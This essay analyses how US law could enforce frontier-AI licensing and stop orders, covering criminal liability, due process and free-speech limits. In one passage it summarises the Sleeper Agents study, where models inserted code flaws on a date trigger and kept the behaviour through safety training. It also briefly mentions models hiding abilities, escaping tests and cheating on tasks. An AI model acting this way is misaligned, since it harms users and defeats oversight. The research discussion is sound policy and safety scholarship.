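One unlicensed training run could lead to a refused licence, a stop order, an injunction, a civil penalty and a prosecution. Officials could use the same records for all five, but they would have to prove different facts to different people. The table compares the five routes under American federal law, assuming that Congress has passed both a licensing law and the emergency power in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. Where statutes vary, it gives the usual rule.

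| Route | Fact to be proved | Mental state | Who bears the burden | Standard | Decision-maker | Review on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence refusal | The planned run is acceptably safe; if the developer fails to show this, the agency refuses | None | Developer | Preponderance | Agency | Court asks whether the agency acted reasonably on the evidence it had |
| Stop order | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | None | Secretary of Commerce | "Adequate evidence", which the bill does not define | The secretary, with a hearing if the developer asks | Court asks whether the final order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful |
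| Preliminary injunction | A violation and irreparable harm, with the balance of equities and the public interest in favour | None, unless the underlying law requires one | Government | Both likely; preponderance at the later trial | Federal judge | Court defers to the judge's weighing but decides legal questions afresh |
| Civil penalty | Breach of a specific duty | Often none; sometimes negligence or knowledge | Government | Preponderance | Jury on the violation and judge on the amount, or an agency | Court asks whether a reasonable jury could have found the violation |
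| Prosecution | Every element of the crime | Usually purpose, knowledge or wilfulness; sometimes recklessness | Prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | Unanimous jury | A conviction stands if any rational jury could have reached it; an acquittal is final |

A company that miscounts its operations in good faith has still trained without a licence, so a judge can halt the run and often impose a penalty. Criminal courts are less willing to ignore a defendant's state of mind. The congress.wiki text of S. 2938 mentions no mental state for its daily fine, but a court that treated the fine as criminal would probably require proof of one. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man knew his rifle could fire automatically, although the statute did not mention knowledge. An AI developer might avoid conviction if it did not know that its run was above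 the threshold.

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. The developer bears that burden only when applying for a licence.

Appeal judges seldom reweigh the facts, which helps whoever won the first decision, but they defer less on what a statute means. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have interpreted regulatory statutes for themselves, even where an agency offers a reasonable reading. A developer appealing against a stop order would therefore do better to argue that an unfinished training run is not yet a "frontier model" than to dispute the secretary's view of the test results.

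### Attempt and conspiracy applied to a training run

Suppose a company has bought 100,000 chips and is 60 days into a planned 100-day training run. Its chief executive has written to the head of research that he hopes this run will get them to superintelligence. In tests, the partly trained model beats experts at programming and mathematics but does worse than ordinary professionals at most other work. A statute bans superintelligence, using the same definition as H.R. 10538. Stan describes that definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

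No superintelligence exists, so a prosecutor would have to charge an attempt or a conspiracy. The usual starting point for attempt is the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Many states have copied parts of it, and most federal courts use its test, which requires that the defendant acted with the purpose of committing the crime and took a substantial step toward it. Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so Congress would have to forbid attempts in the AI statute itself, as Sanders and Casar propose.

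A substantial step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. The chip order does not do this by itself, because the company could use the same chips to serve its customers. The code gives the example of possessing materials specially designed for an unlawful use, but AI chips are general-purpose. Sixty days of training is much better evidence, but only of an intention to train a large model. Proof that the company meant to train a superintelligent one would have to come from the memo.

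Purpose here means the executive consciously aimed to produce the forbidden system. His lawyers would say he was expressing a hope, as company founders often do. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim at superintelligence, and Meta named its AI division after it later that year. Such statements prove a general ambition, but not that anyone expected a particular training run to achieve it, and a jury might reasonably doubt that the executive thought this one would.

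The definition also makes intent harder to prove. The executive might use "superintelligence" in his memo to mean a machine that outthinks all of humanity, which is more powerful than the statute requires. Another executive might never use the word but write that the model should outperform professionals at most office jobs, which is closer to the legal definition. The jury would have to translate each phrase into a number of domains, a group of humans to compare with and a set of tests. Researchers have not agreed on any of these, so the prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant intended to meet a standard that did not exist when he wrote the memo.

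The test results could help either side. An attempt need not succeed, and under the Model Penal Code it need not even be possible, because the court judges the defendant's conduct by the circumstances as he believed them to be. The prosecutor could therefore argue that the executive had tried and had so far failed. The defence could answer that he had seen the results by day 60 and no longer expected to reach superintelligence.

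The company might also have promised to stop in time. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, lists several such promises, including OpenAI's to "halt further development" if its technology outgrew its safeguards. Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. A sincere plan to stop short of superintelligence would remove that harm, so the prosecutor would have to show that the promise was insincere. The sponsors argue that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise.

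Conspiracy can apply earlier, because even an innocent-looking chip order can count as the act that advances the plan. Executives of the same company can conspire with one another, but each must have shared the unlawful purpose. A conspiracy charge therefore has the same problems with intent and definition. It would also leave out most of the staff, because an engineer who fixed network faults, for example, might have had no view about what the finished model would be.

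Reason points out that the criminal penalties in H.R. 10538 cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and evidence that a developer ignored a safety researcher's warning might prove it. The recklessness standard would help a prosecutor mainly after a forbidden system existed, because attempt generally requires purpose even when the completed crime does not. The bill partly avoids this problem by also banning systems with a precursor characteristic. If the half-trained model can already deceive people, the crime is complete on day 60 and the prosecutor does not have to charge an attempt.

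### Why unlicensed training is easier to prove

Suppose instead that the statute makes it a crime to wilfully train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster passes the threshold on day 29 and reaches about 2 × 10²⁶ by day 60. At two-thirds of that speed, it would still reach about 1.4 × 10²⁶ by then. Prosecutors could use the company's records and the agency's register of licences to prove the violation to a jury without any debate about intelligence.

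The prosecutor would still have to prove wilfulness. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), which concerned a man who sold guns in New York without a federal licence, the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the licensing rule. Bryan had used other people to buy the guns and had promised to file off the serial numbers. An AI company that rented chips under five names, or carried on after the agency refused its application, would give prosecutors similar evidence.

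Attempt charges also work much better with this crime. If agents arrived on day 10, the company would have used only about a third of the permitted computing power. But a training plan that scheduled 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations would show that the company intended to exceed the limit, and ten days of training would be a substantial step.

At least one AI bill already uses inchoate liability in this way. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which Senator Hawley introduced that January, would ban exports of AI technology to China. It would also apply to anyone who wilfully attempts or conspires to break the ban, with the criminal penalties of the 2018 export control statute, which go up to 20 years in prison. A jury would have to decide whether someone tried to send the technology to China, without having to predict what the technology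 might become.

### The case for criminal liability

A company cannot serve a prison sentence for its executives, and a rich founder cannot pay to avoid one. Criminal law can also hold executives responsible for work they delegate. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president for rats in a Baltimore warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem but had not. His fine was only $250. In 2016 a federal appeals court used the same doctrine to uphold three-month jail terms for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

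The threat of prison matters most where fines don't deter, either because a company treats them as a business cost or because its founders would build superintelligence however large the fine. If a project is hidden from regulators, authorities need the power to enter the building.

Criminal investigators can search a company without warning if a judge issues a warrant. The warrant requires probable cause, which means only a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Under the federal rules, agents may seize evidence and property used to commit the crime, which could include the model weights and perhaps the chips. A criminal case can therefore stop a training run months before trial. In a civil lawsuit, the company usually learns of the case from the complaint and has time to move files. Regulators can inspect licensed sites, but an unlicensed developer has never agreed to admit them.

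Prosecutors can also offer leniency to an engineer who explains where the copies are. If an executive flees abroad, prosecutors can request extradition. Extradition treaties generally cover only conduct that both countries treat as a serious crime, so an American request would fail in a country that had no comparable law on AI training. Still, a civil regulator can't request extradition, and courts abroad seldom enforce another country's penalties.

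Finally, a criminal conviction condemns what the defendant did. Someone who pays a civil penalty can describe it as a fee, which is how the parents in Haifa seem to have seen the day-care fine. Some of the bill's supporters think the conduct deserves much stronger condemnation. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the current path will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Anyone who agrees with him would find it strange to punish reckless AI development less severely than bank robbery. Even people who doubt his forecast might accept that deliberately evading a safety check is wrong.

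This is a convincing case for criminal penalties against people who knowingly evade the law, but much less so against people who misjudge what a model will be able to do. Search warrants also depend on a clear offence, because an investigator can show probable cause that a training run is unlicensed far more easily than that it will produce superintelligence.

### Prison terms of up to 20 years

H.R. 10538 would allow prison terms of up to 20 years. ABC News reports that this maximum would apply "in some cases", and Wilkins describes it as the sentence for the worst offenders. The sponsors' early summary applied the maximum to people who attempt to break the bill's pause or its prohibitions. An executive could therefore face up to 20 years for trying to start a run of 10²⁵ operations during the pause or for building a superintelligent system.

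The existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons is considerably harsher than this, although Sanders and Casar call the two similar. Since 2004 the Atomic Energy Act has set a minimum of 25 years in prison and a maximum of life for anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon, or who attempts or conspires to do so. A person who wilfully builds a nuclear reactor without a licence faces up to ten years, unless they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Building a reactor without a licence is closer to unlicensed AI training, which suggests a maximum below 20 years for a developer with no hostile aim.

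Research on crime gives little reason to expect very long sentences to deter much. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in his review of the evidence, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied arrests in Florida and found that offending fell by only about 2 percent when offenders turned eighteen and began to face much longer adult sentences.

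More severe punishment does have some deterrent effect. California's three-strikes law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for another felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) compared them with people who had been charged with a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser one. Police arrested the first group 17 to 20 percent less often, a modest reduction for such a large increase in punishment.

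These studies mostly concern young men and street crime. An AI executive is older, plans months ahead and can ask a lawyer what the sentence would be, so the length of the sentence might affect the executive's decision more. But the executive would also consider how likely a conviction was. A 1 percent chance of 20 years and a 10 percent chance of two years both give an expected sentence of 0.2 years, and Nagin's review suggests that the shorter, likelier sentence would deter more people. The government could raise the chance of conviction cheaply, because only a few companies can train frontier models and inspectors could visit all their large data centres.

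An experiment in New Jersey supports using short jail sentences to back up civil penalties. David Weisburd, Tomer Einat and Matt Kowalski (2008) studied people on probation who had not paid court-ordered fines. They randomly assigned some to a programme that threatened them with jail if they still did not pay, and this group paid considerably more often than people on ordinary probation. The threat was credible because an official could easily see who had paid.

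### The case against criminal liability

Criminal penalties can discourage legal research, especially when the law's limits are unclear. ITIF argues that a ban on more capable AI would slow medical research. If so, fear of prison could also slow medical research that the ban permits, because a university's lawyers may reject any project that might be a crime.

Safety research could suffer too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations deliberately trained models to behave deceptively. The models wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour. Read literally, H.R. 10538 would make it unlawful to develop or possess such a model, because the bill includes the capacity to deceive humans among its precursor characteristics.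 Some researchers trying to detect deception would therefore be among the people most at risk of prosecution.

A criminal trial also comes too late to stop a training run. Police arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a month after it collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him eleven months after his arrest, which is fast for a large fraud case but long enough to finish three 100-day training runs. Seizing servers early would help, but a company could ask a judge to return its property if prosecutors brought no charges.

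A jury can only convict or acquit. It cannot order the company to pause at 2 × 10²⁶ operations and repeat a test. If jurors think the defendant only probably broke the law, they have to acquit. The prosecution cannot appeal the acquittal, and the company may present it as proof that its work was safe. Prosecutors can instead agree to postpone charges while a company improves its practices under an outside monitor, but a regulator can impose the same conditions without threatening anyone with prison.

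Perhaps the most practical objection to criminal liability is that people who fear prosecution stop talking. Regulators depend on staff to report that a model has hidden an ability or escaped from a test, and the person who noticed the problem may also have helped to cause it. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg (2003), who worked for the Danish air traffic service, wrote that it had received about 15 reports a year before the change and 980 in the year after. The new law also punished controllers who failed to report, so protection from punishment may not explain the whole increase. Even so, an AI law that threatened 20 years in prison for reckless development would give a worried engineer a strong reason to consult a lawyer before reporting a problem to the regulator.

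Punishing people for conduct so far removed from any harm also raises a moral objection. A person who aims a gun at someone needs only to pull the trigger. For a training run to kill anyone, the model would have to become dangerous, its safeguards would have to fail, and the model or a user would then have to cause the harm, and any of these steps might never happen. Criminal law does punish some risky conduct before it hurts anyone, such as drunk driving, but decades of accident records show how much alcohol increases the danger, and nobody has comparable records for frontier training runs.

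That objection has much less force against the crime of training without a licence. A pilot who flies without a certificate may land safely, but has still skipped a check that protects the public and that every other pilot must pass. The wrong is complete at takeoff, so a court can punish it in proportion without having to know whether the aircraft would have crashed.

### Combining civil tools with a narrow crime

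A legislature could therefore use civil law to judge the danger and criminal law to punish deliberate evasion. An agency would decide whether a training run was safe enough to license. If a company trained without a licence, the agency could order it to stop, ask a judge for an injunction and seek a civil penalty, whatever the company had intended. Prosecutors would bring charges only if someone wilfully trained without a licence or defied an order.

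The FRONTIER Act does half of this, since Rep. Trahan's office describes wilful violations of an emergency order as criminal. If the secretary served an order on the company in the earlier example on day 60, and the cluster was still training on day 65, the prosecutor would have to prove that the executives had received the order and deliberately kept the chips running. But the bill licenses outside verifiers, not training runs, so a company would commit no crime under this section by starting a dangerous run that it had not yet been ordered to stop.

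The Atomic Energy Act shows how Congress could put the whole sequence in one statute:

- Nobody may build, possess or use a nuclear reactor without a licence, subject to narrow exceptions for the government.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a licence for a false statement or a broken condition.
- The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against a violation, including one that is about to happen.
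- The commission can impose civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation per day, a figure that later adjustments for inflation have more than tripled.
- Wilfully breaking the licence requirement, or attempting or conspiring to do so, carries up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to life if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.
- Other wilful violations, including of many of the commission's rules and orders, carry up to two years, or 20 with the same hostile intent.

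The punishment in this scheme depends heavily on the defendant's state of mind. An operator who makes an honest mistake may lose the licence or pay a penalty. One who knowingly ignores the licensing rule risks ten years in prison, and only a person with a hostile purpose risks a life sentence. An AI law could copy this scale, and prosecutors would have to prove a hostile purpose only in the rare cases that justified the longest sentences.

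A near-accident at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio shows how the tools work. In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year because they suspected cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. The operator, FirstEnergy, gave assurances about its past inspections, and the commission let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The reactor stayed shut for two years.

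The commission fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005. The next year the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the commission. Juries later convicted two of its employees of making false statements and acquitted a consultant. Neither employee went to prison. Only the draft order could have stopped the reactor in time. The criminal cases concerned written lies, which were much easier to prove than the chance of a meltdown. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to an agency about something important, so it would cover a false safety case in an application to train an AI model.

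### What the combined design leaves unsolved

The narrow crime gives developers a clear rule, lets prosecutors rely on records and keeps honest misjudgements out of the criminal courts. It would also protect safety researchers, who could study deceptive models under a licence or below the threshold. And because the crime is easy to define, investigators could get a search warrant during the run.

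Criminal liability would not improve the agency's judgement. If officials license a run that turns out to be dangerous, the company commits no crime by carrying it out, at least until someone orders it to stop. The design also does not cover a developer that reaches a dangerous ability with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A legislature could add a separate crime for knowingly building a system that passes a named test, such as designing a working pathogen, but a prosecutor could use it only once such a system existed.

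Requiring proof of wilfulness also gives companies with good lawyers a defence. A developer might get written advice that further training of an old model does not count towards the threshold, then argue that it honestly believed the run was lawful. The agency could prevent this by answering such questions in advance and publishing its answers. A company that carried on after being clearly told that the training counted would have trouble claiming it had misunderstood the rule.

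Drafters would also have to decide what happens if a company defies an order that later proves mistaken. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld convictions for breaking wartime price controls even though the defendants could not challenge the controls at their criminal trial. The Court allowed this because Congress had given them another way to challenge the controls. Applying that rule to AI would stop companies from continuing a training run in the hope that a jury would later agree with them. But an executive could then go to prison for disobeying an order that the secretary should not have issued.

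A president could use prosecutions, like stop orders, against a disfavoured company, and a criminal investigation can damage a company before a judge has considered the evidence. Congress could require the agency to publish each referral to prosecutors once secrecy was no longer needed, and to include the reasons if prosecutors declined to act. That would expose some favouritism, though probably too late to affect the training run in question.

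## Due process and free speech limits on stopping first

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, which ordinarily means notice and a hearing beforehand. Companies have this right too. If an official halts a training run and hears the developer's side three weeks later, a court may have to decide whether the later hearing satisfied due process.

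Judges usually begin with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Court disagreed and told judges to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the procedure will cause a mistaken loss, and how much further safeguards would reduce it
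- the government's interest, including the burden of providing more procedure

### Weighing a halted training run

The developer's most obvious loss is the use of its chips. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 45 days would cost $216 million at $2 per chip per hour. The company may also lose its lead over competitors, which could be worth more.

Mark and Scher doubt that courts would recognise a property interest in a model that does not exist yet. They cite *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a Wisconsin university did not renew David Roth's one-year teaching contract. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because he had hoped for another year but had no legal claim to one. A developer is in a better position than Roth, however, because it already owns or rents the chips that the order would stop it from using.

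A developer with a licence would have an even stronger claim. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended an uninsured clergyman's driving licence after a child cycled into his car. The Supreme Court held that, before suspending it, the state had to give him a hearing on whether he might have been at fault. Mark and Scher suggest that AI licences should expire unless the agency renews them, so that no developer acquires an indefinite entitlement.

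The risk of a mistake depends on what the official has to decide. Eldridge lost partly because disability decisions usually depend on doctors' written reports, which an official can assess without meeting anyone. Chip records can be assessed the same way, so a hearing would add little to a case about an unlicensed training run. It would add much more to a dispute about whether a half-trained model can design a pathogen, since the answer may depend on how the testers prompted the model and what they counted as success.

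A short written exchange before a stop order can provide some of the benefit of a hearing. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that public employees with protected jobs must get notice of the charges and a chance to reply before they are fired, but that the full hearing can follow. A secretary could likewise send a developer the evidence and allow 24 hours for a written answer. Such an exchange before the June letter to Anthropic would have brought out the disagreement about how serious the flaw in Fable was.

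The public interest in preventing a catastrophe is very strong, but it justifies skipping a hearing only if the harm might come before the hearing could take place. When an official can't tell how soon the harm might come, a very short pause is often best, since each idle day costs about $4.8 million in the example above.

### Cases in which the hearing came later

In 1906 Chicago health inspectors told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. When the company refused, the city blocked deliveries to its warehouse. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy bad food without a prior hearing. The company had objected that there was plenty of time for a hearing because the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage. The Court replied that whether to require a hearing first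 was largely for the legislature to decide. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

Like the poultry in this case, a paused model can be held until a hearing, so the government could cite the case to argue that officials may act even when a danger is not about to spread. But the inspectors could examine the poultry, while an official forecasting what a model will become has nothing comparable to examine. The developer would also have a weaker remedy afterward. Federal law generally bars damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions, so a developer that proved an order mistaken would probably recover nothing.

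The developer might instead claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment for a taking of its property. That claim would be hard to win if the halt were temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to payment.

A closer precedent comes from coal mining, where a 1977 statute requires the Secretary of the Interior to halt surface mining at once if an inspection finds a violation that immediately endangers the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. A federal judge in Virginia blocked these orders because he thought the criteria were too subjective, noting that reviewers had overturned three orders against one company. He also thought the secretary should have 24 hours, not five days, to answer a company's request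 for temporary relief.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). Congress had passed the statute with the 1972 Buffalo Creek flood in mind, when a dam of mining waste collapsed and killed 124 people. The statute defined imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could correct it. The definition also included a test of whether a rational person would accept exposure to the danger for that long. The Court found this more specific than other emergency laws it had upheld. It treated the three overturned orders as evidence that review worked, but added that a pattern of abuse might change its view. An order also expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine.

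*Hodel* is the best authority for stopping a training run before anyone gets hurt, because it allowed an inspector to act before a dam broke. A partly trained model resembles an unstable dam if testers find that it can break into hospital networks and its servers are connected to the internet. If the model is only predicted to gain this ability after another two months of training, the comparison doesn't hold, because there is time for a hearing first.

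In the simpler case of operating without a permit, mining law also allows stop orders. The Office of Surface Mining's *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation; Interim and Permanent Program Regulations* (1982) let the agency issue them to people mining without a valid permit. An AI statute could authorize the same orders for unlicensed training, and an official would be much less likely to misjudge whether a developer has a license than what an AI system will be able to do.

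### Fines that build up before a court rules

The third precedent is the Superfund law of 1980, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order a company to clean up a hazardous waste site if it finds that there "may be" an imminent and substantial danger. A company that disagrees cannot go straight to court. It can do the work and then claim its money back, or refuse and wait for the EPA to sue. In 2010, a company that refused could owe $37,500 a day for up to six years (about $82 million), plus up to three times the EPA's costs if the agency did the clean-up itself.

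General Electric had received at least 68 of these orders. It argued that the fines made refusal too risky, so a company had to spend the money before anyone neutral heard its case. General Electric relied on *Ex parte Young* (1908), in which the Supreme Court held that a law violates due process if its penalties are so enormous that people are afraid to go to court.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the scheme in *General Electric Company v. Jackson* (2010) because it protects a company that refuses to comply. A judge would decide independently whether the company was responsible for the waste. The company would owe fines only if the order was proper and it had wilfully disobeyed without sufficient cause, and even then the judge could decline to impose them. The court also held that a fall in share price, brand value or creditworthiness does not by itself deprive a company of property, because it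 results from investors' reactions. Such losses can still add weight to the first *Mathews* factor when an order deprives a company of property directly.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* complains that the decision forces businesses to go through costly litigation to reach a neutral decision-maker. *General Electric Co. v. Jackson* (2011), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, says the orders can be reviewed "only under threat of penalty".

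The words "may be" help an AI regulator because they show that Congress can let an agency act on a possibility. But under the EPA scheme, a company gets its hearing by refusing to comply and waiting for the EPA to sue. Old waste usually stays where it is during a lawsuit, and the EPA can clean the site itself in an emergency. An AI developer that refused to stop, however, could finish the model before the judge ruled. An AI law therefore has to give prompt review to companies that obey an order to stop.

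### Review under the two emergency bills

The FRONTIER Act does not define the "adequate evidence" that the secretary must show at a hearing, but federal contracting rules use the same phrase as the standard for suspending a contractor. Under those rules, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than a preponderance of the evidence. That standard is probably acceptable for a short emergency order but harder to defend for a final order that the secretary can renew indefinitely, particularly because the bill provides no new hearing at renewal.

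The hearing might also come too late. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test, and state law gave officials up to 30 days after a hearing to decide whether the suspension was justified. The Supreme Court held that this violated due process because the trainer could serve the whole suspension before getting a decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that used its full ten days to apply could wait until day 40 of a 45-day order.

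A court might accept the delay if someone independent had already checked the evidence. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed regulators to take up to 90 days to decide on a banker's suspension, partly because a grand jury had found probable cause to charge him with a crime. A finding of imminent risk by one of the bill's outside verifiers could serve a similar purpose. Letting the secretary's own department hold the hearing is probably constitutional, because in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) the Court allowed a medical board to investigate a doctor and then judge him.

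The bill's most serious weakness is in its provisions on court review. The U.S. House text lets a court examine a provisional order only after a final order has been issued. If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse, a court might never decide whether the evidence justified it. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the emergency section or to the secretary's structure or authority. It does not clearly cover a claim that the secretary used a valid law to punish a political opponent, although judges usually interpret such limits as still allowing constitutional claims.

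A company that defied the provisional order could owe up to $450 million by day 45, and an executive who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. Superfund excuses a company that has sufficient cause for refusing, but the FRONTIER Act has no such defence to its civil penalties. If the government sues over a final order, the company cannot challenge the order's validity in that case. The judge must grant an injunction if the government proves that the company has violated the order or is about to, even if it does not show irreparable harm.

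These provisions may still survive for final orders, because a company can obey the order, avoid the fines and sue. But the judge can suspend a final order only after concluding that it is unlawful, so the company would stay shut down while the court studied the evidence. A company that obeys a provisional order until it lapses has no way to challenge it in court. Congress could fix this by allowing a lawsuit over any provisional order, including an expired one. It could also excuse fines for a company that paused the run but disputed some other part of the order in good faith.

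The AI Kill Switch Act allows earlier court review. Nothing in the US House text prevents a company from asking the D.C. Circuit on the first day to suspend the order. The secretary must also offer a hearing before imposing penalties. But the bill does not specify who must prove that an incident occurred or how strong the evidence must be. The company can petition the secretary but has no right to a hearing on the order or to see the evidence, so the judges might have little to review. Adding the FRONTIER Act's rule on access to the evidence would solve much of this problem.

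### Prior restraint and licensing

A developer might also argue that an order to stop training violates the First Amendment because it is a prior restraint, a government order that forbids expression before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that it had to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. The order against *The Progressive* is a rare case in which a judge found that the government had met this test.

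In limited circumstances, the government may require a licence to speak. Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore cinema owner, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and required three safeguards for film licensing. The censor must prove the film is unprotected, any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

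If training counted as speech and these rules applied, a licensing law would lose its main advantage. It could no longer require the developer to prove safety, and an agency could not block an application by leaving it unanswered.

The rules are looser for permits that don't depend on what a person wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city requiring permits for park events of more than 50 people needed only clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court, not the *Freedman* safeguards. A compute threshold looks more like the park's crowd-size threshold than like film censorship.

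### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it, and posting code on the internet could count as export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that his source code, the version programmers write and read, was expression. The panel struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a final answer and barred court review. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the decision as a precedent, and the government relaxed its rules before another ruling.

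Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Officials would let him export a printed book chapter containing the code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but added that when the government has an interest in controlling code, a judge should also consider what the code can do. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

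### Is training conduct or expression?

A developer could argue that training a model is expression because engineers write the training code, choose the texts the model learns from and shape how it answers questions. The developer could compare these choices to editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Users have an interest too, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. However, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

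The developer could also object to a rule that singles out its raw materials. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 each paper bought every year, so only the largest papers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983. A compute threshold similarly targets an input that a few large companies need to produce their work.

An order to stop a training run leaves everyone free to publish the code, discuss the method and criticise the government. It forbids running the code on thousands of chips, and the immediate product of that run is a file of numbers that nobody reads. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights, and they compare a model to a skyscraper whose plans have expressive and functional parts. An architect can publish the plans without a permit but needs one to build the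 skyscraper.

The second view seems stronger for an ordinary compute rule. If a court decided such a rule restricted expression only incidentally, it would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial connection to an important public purpose. Reducing the risk of catastrophe should satisfy that test. Minnesota's tax on ink and paper is a weaker comparison because the state had no safety reason to tax only large newspapers, whereas larger training runs tend to produce more capable models.

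A rule based on what a model may write, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, would be harder to defend. A court could apply strict scrutiny and ask whether the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government would cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the training would lead to a particular attack. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will protect AI development strongly. Following this advice would mean including quick decisions and court review in a licensing law, even though judges may not require them.

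A court would be much more likely to strike down an order forbidding a researcher to publish a training method than an order to switch off the chips. A stop order should therefore not ban discussion of the work unless the government can justify that ban separately.

### Vague definitions and fair notice

Due process also requires a law to give people a fair idea of what it forbids and to limit officials' freedom to enforce it against whomever they like. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation and civil penalties than in criminal law, but less where a law might restrict speech.

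A stop order reduces the notice problem because it tells one company what to do before any penalty begins. Under the FRONTIER Act, each order must describe the dangerous activity with reasonable particularity and give a timeline for compliance, so the company would know which machines to turn off even if it disputed what "impending" means.

The Kill Switch Act has a worse problem, because companies must apply its definitions before they receive an order. A company has to guess whether a model that cheats on a customer's programming task has caused a covered incident, and failing to report one could cost $2 million a day. A developer might respond by reporting thousands of trivial cases, which would hide the serious ones. The secretary could publish examples and set a minimum level of seriousness for reportable incidents.

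H.R. 10538 would face a stricter test because it allows prison sentences for developing a system with a precursor characteristic as broad as the capacity to deceive humans.

An agency can also create a notice problem by applying a new policy to past conduct. The Federal Communications Commission penalised broadcasters for brief swearing and nudity under a policy it adopted after the broadcasts, and the Supreme Court set the penalties aside in 2012. An AI regulator that decided to count further training towards the compute threshold should therefore apply the new rule only to later runs.

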